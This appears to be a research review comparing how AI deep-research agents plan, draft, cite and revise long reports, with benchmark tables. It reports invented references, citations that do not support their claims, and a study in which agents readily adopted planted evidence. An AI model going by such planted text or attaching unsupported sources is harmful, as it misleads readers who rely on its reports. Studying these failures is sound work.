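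Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real works are missing from the databases, so they counted only the increase in unmatched titles over the rate before language models came into wide use. They estimate that papers added in 2025 to the four archives they studied contained 146,932 invented references. Most of the affected papers contained only a few. Peer review rarely caught them. Among preprints on the biology archive bioRxiv that later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

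None of these cases shows how the text was written. A consultant or researcher may have asked a chatbot for references and pasted them into a text they wrote themselves. Sakai and colleagues add that an author can copy a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model.

### Have academic tools solved the problem?

Tay, writing in August 2025, argues that academic research tools such as Undermind, Elicit and SciSpace have largely eliminated invented references but still can't guarantee that a source supports the claim it is cited for. These tools search their own databases of papers and can check every reference against them before the user sees it. Tay considers the general agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, which search the open web, much more likely to invent references.

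The first half of this view is plausible because the identifier method leaves little room for invention, but the direct evidence for it is limited. Tay relies on personal experience and a 2023 thesis that found no invented references in three academic tools. Rao and colleagues examined only general products, so their results fit the view but don't test it. The growing number of invented references in papers doesn't contradict the view, because the authors may have used ordinary chatbots.

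There is more evidence for the second half. Tay estimates from several studies that the best deep research tools support about 80% of their cited claims, close to the best result in DeepTRACE. At that rate, a report with 50 cited claims would have about ten that the cited source doesn't support. Tay finds this acceptable for someone who uses the report to learn about a field and then reads the papers. It is more serious for someone who relies on the report without reading them, as a consulting firm's clients might.

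A program can check whether a cited source exists, but a person or model has to compare the source's meaning with the claim's to check whether it supports the claim. Developers can add identifiers and an address check to any of the four writing procedures, so invented references are a poor reason to choose one over another. The procedure may have more effect on whether the model attaches the right source to each claim, because it determines which notes the model has in its context when it writes the sentence.

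## Is a report better when it is written section by section?

Zhu and colleagues chose section-by-section writing for FS-Researcher because reports written in one pass tended to read like lists of facts, with little explanation. In their test, writing by section raised the RACE score by about five points. A test of WebWeaver found that citations were more accurate when the model was given only the notes for the section it was writing. Neither test counted contradictions between sections, which are one of the main risks of writing this way.

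### How does each section get its notes?

Some early systems searched for notes by section title. According to Li and colleagues, STORM, a 2024 system for writing Wikipedia-like articles, did this and wrote its sections in parallel. They object that searching by title brings in irrelevant evidence and that writing sections separately makes content and style inconsistent. Searching by title can also miss evidence. For the report about free buses, a search for "Effects on traffic" would probably find the road agency's note but might miss the passenger survey.

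Newer systems decide during planning which notes belong to which section. WebWeaver's planning agent searches the web, stores extracts under identifiers and writes those identifiers into the outline. It revises the outline about twice on average as it learns more. A second agent then writes the report:

1. The writer looks up the next section in the outline and retrieves the extracts listed there.
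2. It considers them together with the sections it has already written, and decides which evidence to use and in what order.
3. It writes the section with its citations.
4. The system removes the extracts from the context window and leaves a placeholder. The finished section stays.

For the three notes about free buses, the outline might look like this:

| Section | Notes to retrieve |
|---|---|
| What the town changed | 1 (town council) |
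| Who the new passengers are | 1 (town council), 2 (passenger survey) |
| What happened to car traffic | 2 (passenger survey), 3 (road agency) |

If the planner lists only the road agency's note for the traffic section, nothing in the writer's input shows that the survey is missing. Selecting notes for each section therefore moves part of the risk of overlooking one from the writing to the planning. A program can list the notes that no section uses, but it can't detect that a note used in one section also belongs in another.

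*MuninAI* (2026) describes a system that assigns each note to a sub-question as soon as it writes the note. Each note records a claim, its value and unit, a supporting quote, the reference and the sub-question's identifier. To write about a sub-question, the system looks up all notes with that identifier, so it can't miss one through a poor search. But if the earlier screening step wrongly discards a paper, the paper's findings never reach the report, and nothing alerts the user. In *SearchOS-V1* (2026), the identifiers are also compulsory at the writing stage, because the tool that writes a section requires a list of the evidence the section cites.

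What the identifiers point to also matters. In the AI-Q system, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts taken from single documents, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the condensed notes that normally reach the final writer. Extracts take up more space than condensed notes, but a writer that reads only a few at a time has room for them.

### What happened when FS-Researcher wrote in one pass?

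FS-Researcher's writer loads files from its collection of notes as it needs them, and labels each section in the outline as pending, in progress or complete. To test this procedure, Zhu and colleagues had the same writer produce the whole report in one generation from the same notes. The model was GPT-5. All four qualities in the RACE score fell:

| Quality | Section by section | One pass | Difference |
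|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comprehensiveness | 51.96 | 47.06 | −4.90 |
| Insight | 54.44 | 45.64 | −8.80 |
| Instruction-following | 52.14 | 50.50 | −1.64 |
| Readability | 51.26 | 46.46 | −4.80 |
| Overall | 52.76 | 47.63 | −5.13 |

An overall score of 52.76 means the judge gave the report about 112% of the reference report's total, and 47.63 means about 91%. Zhu and colleagues explain that instruction-following fell least because the one-pass reports, though they contained less analysis, still covered most of what the user had asked for.

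This is close to a direct comparison of the two procedures, but it isn't clear which questions the scores cover. Zhu and colleagues write that they used 10 randomly chosen questions for these tests, yet the scores in the "section by section" column match the system's scores on all 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench. Either the one-pass reports also covered all 100, or the table compares reports on 10 questions with reports on 100, in which case some of the difference may be due to the 10 questions being harder.

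Ordinary variation between runs is probably too small to explain the drop. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) ran another section-by-section system three times on all 100 questions, and the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.31. For 10 questions, we would expect a standard deviation of roughly 1 point (0.31 × √10), still much less than the 5.13-point drop.

The two versions differ in more than the number of generations, because FS-Researcher's writer also goes through a checklist after each section. One item is to check whether any part lists facts without explaining why they matter, a weakness Zhu and colleagues had noticed in one-pass reports. The checklist may explain part of the large difference in insight, and a developer could add a similar check to a single-pass system. If the section-by-section reports were also longer, the judge's preference for length would have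 widened the gap.

The test has no citation results, so it doesn't show which procedure is more faithful to the notes.

### What does selecting the notes change?

Li and colleagues did measure citations, comparing WebWeaver's normal writer with a version that had all the collected evidence in its context throughout. Both wrote the report in several steps, using Claude Sonnet 4. The last row of the table comes from DeepResearchGym, a separate set of questions for which a model judge rates how well a report supports its statements.

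| Measure | All notes | Selected notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insight (RACE) | 42.72 | 50.02 |
| Readability (RACE) | 43.82 | 49.79 |
| Citation accuracy | 86.73% | 93.37% |
| Support (DeepResearchGym) | 90.95 | 98.73 |

The share of citations that don't support their claim fell from 13.3% to 6.6%, which would be a drop from about 27 to 13 in a report with 200 citations.

There are two likely reasons. With fewer notes in view, the model is less likely to overlook a detail or put material in the wrong section, which is how Li and colleagues explain the result. It also has fewer identifiers to confuse. WebWeaver saves about 112 pages per report and writes in about 25 steps. If each step used different pages, the writer would choose among four or five sources at a time instead of 112.

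The citation result is more convincing than the RACE scores because the version with selected notes also produced much longer reports. A judge that favors length would rate those reports higher, but extra length doesn't automatically raise the share of correct citations.

A test by Li and colleagues shows that a writer does better without irrelevant notes. This is indirect evidence against a single pass, which normally includes all the notes. Li and colleagues also conclude that focused, section-by-section writing is "a fundamental requirement" for reliable long reports, but their test can't show this because the version that did worse also wrote in several steps.

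The choice of model made a larger difference than the selection of notes. With the same procedure, citation accuracy was 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, 66% for GPT-oss-120b and 25% for the small Qwen3-30B. Small models often made mistakes in long sequences of tool calls, which this procedure requires because the writer has to retrieve the right extracts for every section. After Li and colleagues trained the small model on about 3,000 records of successful planning and about 3,000 of successful writing, its citation accuracy rose to 86%. These models date from 2025, and current small models may need less help.

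Even strict selection of evidence doesn't guarantee accurate citations. In VeriTrace, a planner assigns two to five pieces of evidence to each point in a section. The writer then sees only the exact quotes for those points, and a program deletes any citation to other evidence. Even so, citation accuracy was 68% with one set of models and 73% with another.

A possible cause is that the planner writes each point from summarized findings and a list of the available evidence, without seeing the quotes, so it can give the writer a claim that is stronger than the evidence. *VERITRAIL* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) argues more generally that a process with several generation steps is more likely to produce unsupported content than one with a single step. This applies most clearly when one step works from the output of another. Writing ten sections from the original extracts adds generations,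 but none of them has to rely on a summary from an earlier one.

### One agent or many

A test in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* is closer to LangChain's experience with parallel writing. The test replaced the usual parallel agents with a single agent, which received the same complete plan and researched and wrote the whole report.

With one agent, the score on DeepResearch Bench II fell from 48.68 to 45.64. The benchmark has about 71 criteria per question, so this is a drop of roughly two criteria per report. On ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 questions with criteria written by experts, the score fell only from 79.14 to 78.49.

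The separate agents may have met those criteria because they searched more, not because they wrote separately. Both results come from subsets of questions that the developers had used before, and the differences were not shown to be statistically significant. The test is better evidence for dividing up research and writing together than for dividing up the writing alone.

A broader comparison in the same report gave a much larger difference. An older LongCat model scored 33.13 on DeepResearch Bench II when it searched and then wrote the report directly, and 48.68 with the full system of planners, parallel agents and editors. The questions differ between the two comparisons, so we can't subtract one result from the other. But a developer who sees a 15-point gain from such a system shouldn't attribute most of it to writing the report section by section.

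### Where do repetition and contradictions come from?

Even if every section is accurate and well written, the report as a whole may not be. The most obvious problem is repetition. For example, two sections might both explain when the bus fares ended.

Selecting notes can also cause contradictions. Suppose one source gives an insurer's total assets as €900 billion and another, a year later, gives €950 billion. The section on that insurer uses the first figure, and the section comparing all ten companies uses the second. Both citations are correct, but if neither section mentions the year, the report contradicts itself. A writer who could see both notes would be more likely to notice the discrepancy.

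Terms can change in the same way. The term might be "new riders" in one section and "former non-users" in the next. A reader can't tell whether these are the same people, and the finding that 12% had driven before applies only to the group in the survey.

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured contradictions directly. Nine systems wrote reports for 100 research tasks that call for text, charts and images. A model judge counted the factual and logical contradictions in each report and converted the count into a consistency score. The paper's own system, TVIR-Agent, writes the sections in order. The table shows six of the nine systems, with all scores out of 100.

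| System | Consistency | Writing quality | Citation support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manus 1.6 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, deep research | 88.5 | 66.9 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 84.0 | 69.4 | 47.5 |
| TVIR-Agent, Qwen3-Max | 83.0 | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| TVIR-Agent, GLM-4.7 | 80.2 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| TVIR-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2 | 69.9 | 51.2 |

TVIR-Agent's citations were better than those of the commercial systems, but its reports were less consistent than most of theirs. The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the most informative because the model is the same. TVIR-Agent scored almost eight points lower on consistency than the commercial version with search, but slightly higher on writing quality. Writing quality includes coherence, so a general rating of the text evidently didn't reflect the contradictions.

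Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. This is plausible because a report with twice as many statements has about four times as many pairs that could conflict. We therefore can't conclude that writing by section caused the lower scores.

### What should the writer know about earlier sections?

WebWeaver's writer keeps the full text of all earlier sections, so it can look up which figure or term it used before. However, it has to reread a draft that keeps growing.

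TVIR-Agent's writer gets only the titles, summaries and subsection structure of the sections it has finished. These would show, for example, that an earlier section covered an insurer's finances, but probably not which year's assets it gave. The writer can also search the web again when its notes are insufficient, which may bring in a figure that no other section has.

Ma and colleagues did not test the writer without the summaries, so we don't know how much the summaries help. When the researchers removed the research notes attached to each section, the average score for the text on 20 tasks fell only from 69.2 to 68.6. The writer may have replaced the missing notes through its own searches.

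VeriTrace checks for repetition before writing any prose. Its planner takes the sections in order and lists the points each will make. It sees the plans for all earlier sections and is instructed to skip any point they already cover. Plans are much shorter than finished text, so the planner can compare a point in the last section with one in the first. It can also drop a proposed section that has too little evidence, which removes one reason for padding. *ScaffoldAgent* (2026) describes a related step in which a system shrinks its outline to reduce redundant branches.

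The writer in VeriTrace also sees the end of the text so far, by default the last 15,000 characters. That is roughly 2,500 English words, or about an eighth of a 26,000-token report. This helps with transitions, but a term defined in the second section may be out of view by the tenth. The system removes the citations from this earlier text so that the writer can't cite a source whose quote it no longer has. A statement that refers back to an earlier finding will therefore have no citation unless the planner has assigned the evidence again.

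VeriTrace deals with some contradictions even earlier. When a new finding conflicts with an old one, it records both, along with which one it kept and why, so two sections are less likely to rely on different figures. But sometimes the reader needs both findings. *MuninAI* notes that papers often disagree and argues that the text should show this instead of averaging their values without saying so. In the insurance example, it is best to give both figures with their years.

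No published test compares these methods directly. Zhao and colleagues ran WebWeaver, FS-Researcher and VeriTrace with the same main model, and the systems' RACE readability scores were 49.2, 49.4 and 49.9. The scores for WebWeaver and VeriTrace varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between runs, so these differences mean little. The methods may work about equally well, or RACE may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference.

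VeriTrace had the highest overall score of the three (52.6, compared with 50.8 for WebWeaver), but its writing procedure is probably not the reason. Without four mechanisms that guide its research, it wrote its reports the same way but scored 49.8.

### Why is parallel writing riskier?

A report with 25 sections has 300 pairs of sections that could repeat or contradict each other (25 × 24 ÷ 2). If a model writes the sections in order and can read everything it has written, it can compare each pair when it writes the later section. If 25 agents write the sections at the same time, they can't compare any of the pairs, so only a shared plan can prevent overlap. The planner has to write that plan before the agents have found most of their evidence.

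| What the writer sees of the other sections | System | Likely to prevent | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of earlier sections | WebWeaver | Repetition, conflicting figures, changed terms | An error that has to be corrected in an earlier section |
| Titles, summaries and structure of earlier sections | TVIR-Agent | Repeated topics | Different figures or terms for the same topic |
| Plans of earlier sections and the end of the text | VeriTrace | Repeated points, abrupt transitions | Changed terms from much earlier |
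| The shared plan only | LongCat | Two agents with the same assignment | Anything the other agents find or write |

Even a good plan can't always prevent repetition. In an example from the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, a user asked for a review of methods for managing investments. One agent wrote about the capital asset pricing model, which explains a share's expected return by how strongly the share moves with the market. Another wrote about the three-factor model, a later alternative. In 1992, the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that market movements alone didn't explain average returns. This finding belongs in both sections, as evidence against the first model and a reason for the second, but neither agent could know how much detail the other had given.

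LongCat's scores are consistent with strong sections in a weaker whole. On its developers' own benchmark, it matched ChatGPT's deep research on content (87.1) and beat it on analysis (70.7 to 66.6), but scored lower on presentation, which covers organization and clarity (53.0 to 74.6). On DeepResearch Bench, it scored higher than three commercial systems on comprehensiveness and insight but lower than two of them on readability. The systems use different models, so parallel writing may be only part of the reason.

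Writing sections in order can also carry an error from one section into later ones, so that the report is consistent but wrong. Independent agents are less likely to copy each other's mistakes, and a disagreement between them can alert an editor to an error, but only if a person or program compares the sections.

### Can a final check fix the problems?

Of these methods, only a check of the whole report can compare every section with every other and also change an early section in light of a later one. It is useful whether the sections are written in sequence or in parallel, but it is essential for parallel writing, where no earlier step does this.

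The check has to cover repeated passages, conflicting numbers and inconsistent terms. FS-Researcher's checklist for the finished report covers missing sections, unmet user requirements and duplicate references, but none of these problems. TVIR-Agent's last step merges the reference lists and renumbers the figures, but doesn't revise the statements in the text.

*Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) describes a more explicit procedure. The agent saves each chapter separately. When it finds a new conflict during its review, it must record the conflict before fixing it, which should make it easier to find every chapter that uses the same figure. It then saves a corrected version of the affected chapter and puts the report together again. Under its instructions, the agent must not replace real content with a short pointer, and must stop revising once the report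 passes the review. The agent in *SearchOS-V1* can make even narrower edits, using a tool that replaces one exact passage and leaves the rest of the section unchanged.

In the investment report, LongCat's Global Editor assigned the detailed account of the 1992 finding to the section on the three-factor model. A Local Editor then shortened the account in the other section to a brief mention and added "discussed in detail in S1.5". This removed the repetition and kept the finding in both places. But in the final report, the heading of the three-factor section no longer included the label "S1.5", so readers could not use the reference to find it.

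Tests of LongCat's editors suggest that one round of editing achieves little. Removing the editors barely changed the score on DeepResearch Bench II (from 48.68 to 48.60) and lowered the score on ResearchRubrics by about one point. These benchmarks mainly reward content, so the developers also had a judge compare the readability of edited and unedited drafts, with 50 meaning no preference. The original editor scored exactly 50 after one round. An improved editor, which also received source excerpts and instructions to check facts, scored 50.4 after one round, 53.3 after two and 54.0 after three.

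## Does it help to start the draft before the research is finished?

Writing often reveals what the notes lack. For example, a writer with one note on bus ridership and another on car traffic may not notice until trying to connect them that neither shows how the new passengers used to travel. If the research has already ended, the writer has to leave the question open or guess. An agent that drafts during its research can still look for a passenger survey.

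Two systems that start the draft before the research is finished, Google's TTD-DR and AgentCPM-Report, scored higher than comparable versions without a developing draft. But FS-Researcher lost more than ten RACE points when its developers had a single agent research and write at the same time. None of these comparisons measured faithfulness to the sources.

### How does Google's draft-based agent work?

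Han and colleagues introduced the Test-Time Diffusion Deep Researcher (TTD-DR) in July 2025. It starts from a rough first draft, much as a diffusion model starts from corrupted text. The name is only an analogy, since TTD-DR runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro without any special training.

The system first writes a plan P and a draft R₀, mostly from what the model knows from training. It also keeps a list Q of its search questions and a list A of the answers. With q as the user's request, the algorithm then runs as follows:

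1. Start round t. The system allows up to 20 rounds.
2. Qₜ = question(q, P, Rₜ₋₁, Q, A). A model writes a new search question aimed at a gap in the latest draft.
3. Add Qₜ to the list of questions.
4. Aₜ = answer(Qₜ). The system searches the web and condenses what it finds into an answer.
5. Add Aₜ to the list of answers.
6. Rₜ = revise(q, Rₜ₋₁, Q, A). A model rewrites the draft, adding details or correcting what was there.
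7. Stop if the model ends the search. Otherwise, start the next round.

For the report about free buses, the first draft might claim that most new passengers used to drive, because that sounds plausible. If line 2 produces the question of how they used to travel, line 4 can find the survey, and line 6 can replace the claim with the correct figure of 12%. The model in line 4 is given the search question but not the draft, so it is less likely to pick evidence that fits the draft, though the wording of the question can still influence what it picks.

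In TTD-DR, a final agent writes the report from the accumulated answers and revisions, rather than using the last draft as the report. For long reports, a model judge then comments on the result, and the system revises it once. The process therefore ends much like a single-pass system with one revision. The draft mainly guides the search, although the final agent can also reuse its text.

### How much does the draft add?

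Han and colleagues started with a basic agent that plans, searches and writes but keeps no draft. They then added "self-evolution", which improves individual steps. For example, the system writes three answers to each search question and merges them. It also revises the plan and the final report once in response to a judge's comments. Finally, they added the draft.

The first two columns below show how often a judge preferred the system's reports to those of OpenAI's agent, on 205 research requests and on DeepConsult, a set of 102 business requests. The other columns show the share of short answers that were correct. HLE contains very difficult academic questions, HLE-search is a sample of 200 HLE questions that require searching, and GAIA contains practical questions that take several steps to answer.

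| Version | Research requests | DeepConsult | HLE-search | HLE | GAIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.0% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 21.6% | 61.8% |
| Basic agent | 39.4% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 28.6% | 61.8% |
| With self-evolution | 60.9% | 59.8% | 30.6% | 29.4% | 63.0% |
| With self-evolution and draft | 69.1% | 74.5% | 33.9% | 34.3% | 69.1% |

For long reports, self-evolution raised the win rate by 21.5 and 35.3 points, and the draft added another 8.2 and 14.7. The judges in self-evolution give feedback on helpfulness and comprehensiveness, the same two qualities that decide the final comparison, so part of its gain may come from tailoring the reports to the evaluation. The drafting rounds don't use such feedback. But no version had the draft without self-evolution, so we don't know what the draft would add to the basic agent.

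The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also not very reliable. Han and colleagues chose it after comparing three models with human raters on 200 reports. They had good reason to, since it agreed with the humans 60.8% of the time, compared with 51.1% and 47.8% for the other two models. But the humans agreed with each other 69.0% of the time, and Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with theirs.

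Chance also makes these gains uncertain. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the standard error is almost 5 points for the 8.2-point gain and about 6.5 points for the 14.7-point gain.

The short-answer questions are better evidence that the draft helps, because each has a known correct answer and the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste in reports. The draft raised the share of correct answers by 3.3 percentage points on HLE-search, 4.9 on HLE and 6.1 on GAIA. HLE has about 2,000 text questions, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance.

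The draft also seems to improve the search. With a draft, the share of new material in the system's search questions was over 12 percentage points higher, according to a model's count. The version with a draft had a win rate after nine rounds that was 4.2 points higher than the version without one had after 20, so more searching can't explain the whole gain.

These tests show little about faithfulness. Accuracy is one of four criteria for helpfulness, but the judge gives an overall preference and doesn't check claims against their sources. A correct short answer doesn't show that the rest of the text is correct either. Self-evolution may also hide disagreements between sources. When the system merges several answers to a search question, its instructions are to reconcile conflicting information logically. If two sources give different figures for car traffic, the merged answer may contain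 only one, and then the draft won't show the conflict.

### Can a small model find the gaps in its own draft?

*AgentCPM-Report* (February 2026) describes an agent that doesn't write its first draft from memory. Its model has eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is small enough to run on a user's own hardware. This matters to users who don't want to upload private documents. The developers argue that a small model is bad at making a complete outline in advance, and that even a good outline misses connections that appear only during writing. Their agent therefore starts with a sparse outline and extends it:

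1. After a first search, it lists only the main sections, with a short aim for each.
2. It takes the sections in order. For each one, it reads the draft so far, searches for evidence and writes the text with citations.
3. It reads the whole draft, picks the section that most needs more depth and divides it into subsections.
4. It searches for evidence on the new subsections, writes them and returns to step 3. It stops when it judges the report complete or has deepened the outline 12 times.

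In the report about free buses, a section that says only that car traffic fell 4% might get subsections on the roadworks and on how many passengers used to drive.

To test the procedure separately from the small model's training, the developers used it with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that had not been trained for this task. It got an overall RACE score of 50.72, compared with 49.90 for a version that made a detailed outline from search results and then kept to it. The largest gain was in insight (1.19 points). The overall gain of 0.82 points is small, because two runs of the same system would typically differ by about 0.4 points if their scores vary as much as VeriTrace's.

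In another test, the developers forced the trained agent to deepen its outline between 0 and 15 times. Scores for comprehensiveness and insight rose by nearly six points and leveled off at around nine steps. But each step also adds text, and model judges tend to prefer longer reports, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from finding real gaps.

Training made a larger difference than the writing procedure. The small model scored 46.73 after learning from examples by a larger model, 48.81 after practicing individual skills such as searching and planning, and 50.11 after training on complete reports. Teaching it when to stop was difficult because the larger model often stopped at a bad time too, so the developers made the larger model deepen each report 12 times, scored all the intermediate drafts and ended each example at the best one. This raised the score after the first training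 stage from 45.80 to 46.73.

The last training stage rewarded the agent for the same four qualities that RACE scores, using criteria generated in the same way as the benchmark's. The final score therefore partly measures how well the agent learned to satisfy that kind of judge. The agent's reports scored very well on insight (52.64) but much lower on readability (44.17), where Google's agent scored 50.00.

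The developers paid less attention to citations. An earlier stage of training penalized unsupported claims, but the last stage didn't reward faithfulness, and the developers report no FACT scores. On DeepResearchGym, the agent averaged 98.5 out of 100 across six qualities, including support for its statements. But scores that close to the maximum make problems hard to detect, and the developers didn't use this benchmark to compare the two writing procedures. The agent's search database also consists mostly of abstracts, where a finding can sound more certain than it does in the full paper.

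### Why did a single agent do worse in FS-Researcher?

FS-Researcher normally finishes its notes before a separate agent starts writing. Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when one agent does both jobs in the same session. The agent had three sessions and had to deliver a finished report at the end of each. All scores fell:

| Quality | Two agents | One agent | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
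| Comprehensiveness | 51.96 | 40.90 | −11.06 |
| Insight | 54.44 | 37.55 | −16.89 |
| Instruction-following | 52.14 | 46.30 | −5.84 |
| Readability | 51.26 | 44.78 | −6.48 |
| Overall | 52.76 | 42.41 | −10.35 |

Zhu and colleagues give two explanations. One is premature synthesis, where the agent draws its findings together before it has enough evidence. The other is competition for context, where web pages, notes and a long report have to share the same window, leaving less room for each.

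The losses fit both explanations. Compared with the version that kept the separate research but wrote the report in one pass, the single agent lost another 8 points on insight and 6 on comprehensiveness, but less than 2 on readability. Since readability fell so little, the main problem was probably weak research.

The test doesn't show how much of the drop came from mixing research and writing, because the single agent also had less time. The normal system has three sessions for research and then as many as it needs for writing. The single agent also had to write a complete report after the first session, when it may have known little about the subject. As with the test of one-pass writing, it is unclear whether this test used 10 or 100 questions.

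LongCat's single agent researched and wrote the whole report from a finished plan, and its scores dropped much less from its system's normal level. A good plan may therefore prevent much of the drop.

### Do the results conflict?

The three tests answer different questions:

| | TTD-DR | AgentCPM-Report | FS-Researcher with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the first text | Mostly the model's training | Search results | Search results |
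| Role of the draft | Guides the next search | Guides new subsections and becomes the report | Has to be a finished report after every session |
| What the model has in context | Draft and condensed answers | Draft and evidence for one section | Web pages, notes and report together |
| Alternative in the test | Same agent without a draft | Detailed outline fixed in advance | Separate agents for research and writing |
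| Effect | Win rate up 8.2 and 14.7 points | RACE up 0.8 points | RACE down 10.4 points |

TTD-DR shows that an agent can ask better search questions if it reads a draft first. FS-Researcher shows that an agent does badly if it has to research and write finished reports in the same few sessions. These findings can both be true because TTD-DR avoids much of the competition for context by discarding the documents behind its answers, and its early drafts don't have to be complete or well written.

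The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, however, raises three objections to keeping a full draft during research. The draft takes up context space needed for evidence, early findings can steer later searches, and each update regenerates text that the new evidence doesn't affect. LongCat therefore improves a plan instead of a draft. For the report on investment methods, for example, a model reviewing the plan flagged the omission of "Deep Portfolio Theory". Another model added the topic before any agent had written a section, and the final report covered it.

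A plan takes much less work to rewrite than a report, but more rewriting doesn't always improve the report. On one set of questions, combining the plans of three agents raised the report score from 81.67 to 85.13. Further rounds of criticism made the plan more complete, but the reports scored slightly lower, at 84.34 after one round and 84.89 after two. Checking a plan can reveal missing topics, but some gaps appear only in the draft, such as a paragraph that consists of two figures with no explanation. AgentCPM-Report looks for gaps of this kind. No published test compares improving a plan with improving a draft for the same amount of work.

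Separating research from writing doesn't prevent premature conclusions either. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) studied LangChain's Open Deep Research, which writes only after the research is over. They call it "premature commitment" when an agent accepts a claim, favors or rejects an explanation, or drafts a conclusion without enough evidence. With GPT-4o, later evidence invalidated 31.7% of the agent's commitments. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may commit less readily.

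The agent's starting point made a large difference. The researchers ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and had the agent start from one of them. Later evidence invalidated 24.0% of its commitments when it started from the most plausible belief, compared with 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. The agent also found fewer of the insights experts expected when it started from the least plausible belief. A first draft written from memory contains many such starting beliefs. We therefore expect such a draft to help most on subjects the model knows well and to do the most harm on recent or obscure ones.

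### Do unsupported statements in an early draft survive?

TTD-DR's algorithm could let a false claim in the first draft reach the final report, though nobody has measured this directly. The search questions target gaps in the draft, and a confident false sentence doesn't look like a gap. If the first draft says that most new passengers used to drive, the system may treat that point as covered and search for the cost of the scheme instead. If the draft contained 200 claims and each of the 20 search questions tested five different ones, half the claims would go unchecked. The final agent receives the revised drafts as well as the search answers, so it may copy an unchecked claim into the report and attach a source that seems to fit.

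AgentCPM-Report is less exposed to this problem because it searches before it writes each section. But its later steps are better at adding text than correcting it. When the agent rereads its draft, its instructions are to look for a section to expand rather than a claim that needs evidence.

An early statement can easily influence an agent. Abaskohi and colleagues gave Open Deep Research planted evidence at the start of its runs. The agent adopted the planted position before finding independent support on the web in 56% of runs when the evidence supported a position, 62% when it contradicted the position and 39% when it distracted from the question. These figures measure how often the agent accepted a claim too early, not how often the claim reached the final report.

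Rewriting may not remove such a claim. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of requests that differed in one fact about the user, then checked which version of the user each recommendation suited. Of the 41 recommendations that suited the right user in the last draft, 39 still did in the final report, even though the agents often rewrote much of the text. This persistence was good here, but a false conclusion might persist in the same way.

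In 84 of 86 runs, the agents saved their first draft only after their last search, so the comparison only shows what happens when an agent rewrites a text without new evidence. It also shows that agents rarely save a draft during research unprompted, so a developer who wants one has to build it into the procedure.

Models also seem to retract few claims when they revise. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports this for GPT models revising paragraphs under a standard prompt. The models retracted overstated claims at least twice as often as supported ones, but about a third of GPT-6 Astra's retractions affected claims that the judge had labeled as supported.

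A more reliable method is to record what each part of the draft depends on. Abaskohi and colleagues gave the Open Deep Research agent a record that links sources, claims, plans and pieces of draft text. Before the agent accepts a claim, a model estimates how hard the claim would be to undo, and the system can make the agent wait for more evidence. If later evidence contradicts an accepted claim, the system retracts it and marks the text that relies on it as outdated, but keeps independent findings. This reduced the share of commitments that later evidence invalidated from 31.7% to 13.1%, and made the agent about 14% slower. The method depends on a model recording the links correctly, which the researchers did not test separately.

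A simpler precaution would be to use the draft only to choose searches, and give the final writer the notes without the draft. An unsupported sentence in the draft could still misdirect a search, but the writer couldn't copy it into the report. The writer would also lose any useful explanations that appear only in the draft. TTD-DR can save its intermediate drafts, so researchers could test the writer with and without the draft by marking the unsupported claims in the first draft and counting how many remain in each final report.

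## Does revising a finished report make it better?

Self-Refine, published in 2023, is the best-known early method for having a language model revise its own output. The model comments on what it wrote and then rewrites it. According to *Aegix Pulse* (2026), this improved results on a range of tasks without additional supervised training. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* cites later studies in which such gains were fragile because models often failed to find their own mistakes. Rereading a draft gives the model no new information. If the draft says that most new bus passengers used to drive, the model needs the survey to see that only 12% did.

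In tests on whole reports, agents made most of the changes that users asked for, but damaged other content and lost citations. Methods that leave most of the text alone preserve more of the other content, though their developers haven't measured citation accuracy.

### What happens when a user asks for a change?

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested five agents on 266 research questions: OpenAI's agent with the o4-mini model, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research with GPT-4.1-mini, and two agents with open models, Tongyi DeepResearch and DR Tulu. Each agent wrote a report and then revised it after one of three kinds of feedback:

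- **Content:** The researchers picked a criterion that the draft didn't fully meet, and a model turned it into a casual request from a user. One such request asked for a part on how small, high-quality datasets can match much larger ones.
- **Format:** A model asked for a change that should leave the content alone, such as a glossary or more varied sentences.
- **Reflection:** The agent was only told to reflect on its report and revise it.

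Two measures describe the result. The incorporation rate is the share of requested changes that the agent made. The break rate is the share of earlier content that got worse:

break rate = covered criteria that score lower after the revision ÷ criteria covered before the revision

A criterion counts as covered if the earlier draft met it at least partly. Suppose a draft about free buses covers ten criteria, and the user asks for the cost of the scheme. The agent adds the cost but drops the roadworks and reduces the survey result to a vague remark. The incorporation rate is 100%, and the break rate is 20% (2 of 10).

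The table gives break rates for all three kinds of feedback. The last two columns show how coverage and citation accuracy changed after content feedback, in percentage points, averaged over the three question sets.

| Agent | Break rate, reflection | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Coverage | Citation accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 14.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% | −5.9 | −14.5 |
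| Perplexity | 20.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% | −10.1 | −19.5 |
| LangChain | 8.5% | 38.6% | 23.9% | −8.5 | −6.9 |
| Tongyi | 9.9% | 31.5% | 23.2% | −5.0 | n/a |
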